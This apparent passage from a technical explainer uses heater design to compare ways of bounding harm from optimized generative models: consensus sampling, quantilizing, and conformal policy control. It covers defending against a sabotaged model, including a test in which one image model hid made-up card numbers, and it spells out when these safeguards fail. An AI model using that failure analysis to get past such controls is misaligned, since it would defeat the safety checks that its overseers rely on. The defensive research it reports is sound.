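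A single round returns the hazardous heater with probability 0.0001, another design with probability 0.75, and nothing with probability 0.25. The chance that three rounds all return nothing is 1.6%. A program that drew from one of the three models at random would return the hazardous heater one time in six.

The bound follows from what a single round does. Picking a model at random gives a design its average probability over all $k$ models, and the acceptance step replaces that average with the average of the $s$ lowest. The $s$ lowest probabilities can't average more than those of the $s$ safest models. Over $R$ rounds, therefore, the chance of returning any design is at most $R$ times its average probability under the $s$ safest models. If $h_S$ is the average expected hidden cost of those models, then

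$$\text{expected hidden cost} \le R\,h_S,$$

counting abstention as harmless. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can reduce the worst-case increase in risk without abstaining more often.

With $s = 1$, a design's chance in each round is the lowest probability any model gives it, as in the cautious imitator. The company would need only one safe model, but one bad model could make the program abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the others produce.

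### Quantilizing the consensus

A quantilizer needs many designs to choose from, so the company will probably keep running the sampler until it has enough. The factor $R$ then no longer applies, because it relied on abstention to keep the risk down. Let $Z$ be the chance that a single round returns a design, 0.75 in the example. Among the designs that the program does return, each is at most $1/Z$ times as probable as under the safest models. The bound after quantilizing is therefore

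$$\frac{h_S}{Z\,q}.$$

With $Z = 0.75$ and $h_S = 0.0001$, this is 1.3%. With $Z = 0.05$, it is 20%.

The company can avoid the factor $1/Z$ by counting abstentions as blanks. It runs the sampler 1,000 times with one round each and picks at random from the 10 best designs, or returns nothing if there are fewer than 10. The bound is then $h_S/q$, or 1%, for any $Z$, but the expected score is lower. With $Z = 0.05$, the 1,000 attempts return only about 50 designs, so the company chooses from the top fifth of them. If scores are normally distributed, this gains about 1.4 standard deviations instead of 2.7.

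$Z$ depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all designs, of the lower of the two probabilities they assign, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. If two of three models are safe and those two have an overlap of 0.2, Kalai and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of abstention to at most $0.9^R$.

Two good models can overlap very little on long files. Suppose that at each command they put 95% of their probability on the same options and 5% on different ones. Over 60 commands, their overlap falls to $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. At that overlap, the theorem requires 129 rounds to bring the chance of abstention below 5%. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which language models overlapped very little even when researchers had trained them the same way.

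One proposal is to train or prompt models to aim at a common distribution. For example, a small trusted model could write every design, using short hints from several more powerful models. If one hint were "use a ceramic element", most of the wording and dimensions in the small model's design would be the same whichever powerful model had supplied the hint. The details are left to future research.

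The main practical test used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of it, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each image. In 30 trials with $s = 2$, the sampler never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round and in none with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and overlapped completely. Thirty trials without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

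### When all the models learned from the same record

The consensus bound compares the program with its safest models, not with human engineers. Suppose the company trains three models on the same record, and 1% of a model's output consists of spurious heaters that outscore every human design. The table shows the results for $s = 2$, by how many of the models produce the same spurious heaters.

| Models that share the error | Spurious share of accepted designs | Spurious share after quantilizing, $q = 1/100$ |
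|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 0.5% | 50% |
| All three | 1% | 100% |

If only one model produces a spurious heater, the two lowest probabilities for it are both zero, so the program never accepts it. If all three models produce it, the program accepts it as readily as any other design, so using three models is no better than using one.

Consensus sampling therefore works well against chance errors in training and sabotage of a single model, but not against errors that come from the record of human designs. If the record has no boat heaters, all three models may learn the same exception for boats. Training each model on a different company's designs would help, because an exception would have to fit several records. But the models' outputs would also overlap less, since companies design differently.

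A later paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), modifies the sampler so that it never abstains. The program remembers the designs it rejected. If all $R$ rounds fail, it takes the few that had the highest chance of acceptance and returns the one with the largest total probability under the models that rate it most likely. The bound becomes

$$R\,h_S + (1-Z)^R\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that this fallback returns a harmful design.

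The paper treats the added term as negligible, which is true only if $Z$ is fairly large. After 20 rounds, $(1-Z)^R$ is about one in a million for $Z = 0.5$, but 12% for $Z = 0.1$ and 82% for $Z = 0.01$. A quantilizer would then multiply the added term by up to $1/q$. The original sampler abstains in these low-overlap cases, and a heater company would probably rather call an engineer than take the best of the rejected designs.

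### Setting the cap from tests

The remedies so far try to keep the program close to something the company already trusts. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead measure how much harm the program's own output does. Conformal methods use a tested sample to give a statistical guarantee about the next case, without assuming a particular kind of distribution.

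The company starts with a safe model, $\hat P$, whose rate of harm it can accept, and an optimized model, $\hat S$, which scores better but might be dangerous. It combines them by capping the probability ratio at a number $\beta$:

$$S_\beta(x) = \frac{\min\big(\hat S(x),\ \beta\,\hat P(x)\big)}{\psi},$$

where $\psi$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small $\beta$ gives the safe model back, and a large one gives the optimized model.

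Suppose the optimized model returns the heater with no cut-out 90% of the time and otherwise copies the safe model, which returns that heater once in 10,000 draws. The combined model returns it 1% of the time with $\beta = 10$ and 9% of the time with $\beta = 100$. The second figure exceeds the 1% that a quantilizer with a ratio cap of 100 would allow, because dividing by $\psi$ raises the cap from $\beta$ to $\beta/\psi$, here about 900.

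The company chooses $\beta$ by testing designs drawn from the safe model. Each test gives a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and $B$, such as 1 for a heater that catches fire and 0 for one that doesn't. The program weights each result by how much more often $S_\beta$ would produce that design than the safe model does. It then starts from a very small $\beta$ and raises it as long as

$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\ell_i + \tilde w_{\max}\,B \le \varepsilon,$$

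where $\varepsilon$ is the risk that the company will tolerate. The $\tilde w_i$ are the weights, scaled so that they and $\tilde w_{\max}$ add up to 1. The last term on the left assumes that the next, untested design does the greatest possible harm and has the largest possible weight. The search stops at the first failure. It doesn't skip ahead to a larger $\beta$ that happens to look safe, because picking the most favourable estimate would favour those that are too low.

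The theorem is that the expected loss of the next design is at most

$$\varepsilon + \max(\varepsilon,\,B-\varepsilon)\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one tested design replaces another. The theorem assumes that the safe model's own expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$, that losses have a known maximum, and that the models give positive probability to the same designs. A plain quantilizer fails the last of these conditions, because it never returns most of the base. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute when there have been several rounds of optimization, so Prinster and colleagues use estimates.

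### How many tests it takes

In this approach, the company tests the model's own designs, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how faithfully the model copies the record.

The cost depends on the number of tests. Suppose the company tests $n$ designs and finds no hazard. The weights average about 1, and the largest is the ratio cap, $\rho = \beta/\psi$. The condition for a loss of at most 1 is then roughly

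$$\frac{\rho}{n+\rho} \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \rho\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

A ratio cap of 100 with a tolerance of 1% requires 9,900 clean tests. The $3/n$ limit would require 30,000, because it gives 95% confidence, whereas this guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of tests. At the same tolerance, 990 clean tests allow a cap of 10, and with fewer than 99 the company can't certify even the safe model. The stent redesign had a budget of fifteen simulations, which is below that minimum.

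Rare hazards also make the result unstable. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 9,900 designs has a 63% chance of including at least one hazardous heater. If that heater has the maximum weight, it lowers the permitted cap from 100 to about 50. This sensitivity to a single test suggests that $\eta$ could be large. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, even an $\eta$ of 0.05 raises the limit from 1% to about 6%.

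Tests also reveal only some harms. A bench test might show that a heater scorches a curtain within an hour, but not that its casing turns brittle after five winters. For harms that the tests miss, the ratio cap still limits expected harm to $\rho$ times the safe model's average. But the company doesn't know that average, so it still has to ask how closely the model resembles human practice.

Like the quantilizer bound, the guarantee is an average over briefs, so it can hold even when the risk for bathroom heaters is much higher than average. Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating if the mix of requests changes.

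### The sequence-design experiment

Prinster and colleagues tested their method on an artificial version of protein design. The task was to find a sequence of 32 symbols, from an alphabet of 32, that contained four hidden patterns. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, much as some proteins can't be made in a laboratory. The safe model was a small language model trained on improvements that an evolutionary search had found. They then trained it for higher scores over 20 rounds, using a method already known to produce many infeasible sequences.

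Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. Control let the researchers set the risk through the tolerance, and the score still improved. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better scores than no control, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

The experiment shows that the method can control a frequent failure that does little harm. An infeasible sequence wastes only one evaluation, so a 60% failure rate is acceptable, and a few dozen tests are enough to measure it. A heater company needs a tolerance of 1% or less, where the number of tests and the stability of the cap matter much more. The same paper limits false medical claims at tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, but with a related method that filters a language model's claims without changing which outputs the model produces.

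Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of tests required. In the heater calculation, all 9,900 tests are needed because of the allowance for the next design. The standard method assumes the same maximum loss at every setting, even a very cautious one. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid rule of that kind. It applies when the new case resembles the tested ones, so it doesn't automatically extend to a program that changes its own distribution. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) looks for the least intrusive change to a fixed decision rule that keeps the chance of a bad outcome within a limit. Jin and Egami's *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) is about choosing which people to treat, not which designs to draw.

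### Choosing among the remedies

The table compares the four for the heater, with a ratio cap of 100.

| Remedy | What it needs | Limit on hazard | What could break the limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's designs | 100 designs for the brief | 1% | Engineers who change how they work | About \$400,000 per brief for new designs |
| Cautious imitator | A list of explanations that includes the true one | 1%, plus the chance of losing the true one | A list with only approximations | No practical version exists |
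| Consensus sampling | Enough safe models that overlap | 1%, if the safest models average 1 in 10,000 | Errors that the models share | Abstention or a lower score |
| Conformal policy control | About 9,900 clean tests | 1%, plus a term for instability | Harms that the tests miss | Testing |

For a single heater, commissioning 100 designs is probably the best choice, because it requires no assumptions about a model. Tests become more attractive when a company has many products. If a test costs \$500, which is also an assumption, 9,900 tests cost about \$5 million, as much as commissioning designs for 12 briefs. A company with 200 briefs would save a lot of money by testing one model for all of them. The company would still be wise to commission designs for bathroom heaters separately, because one can infer very little about the most dangerous brief from an average over 200.

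The company could also combine these remedies by using a consensus of several models as its safe model and then setting the cap from tests. The consensus would remove errors that only one model makes, and the tests would catch the more common of the errors that all the models share. A shared error that no test reveals would remain, and selection could make it up to 100 times as common.
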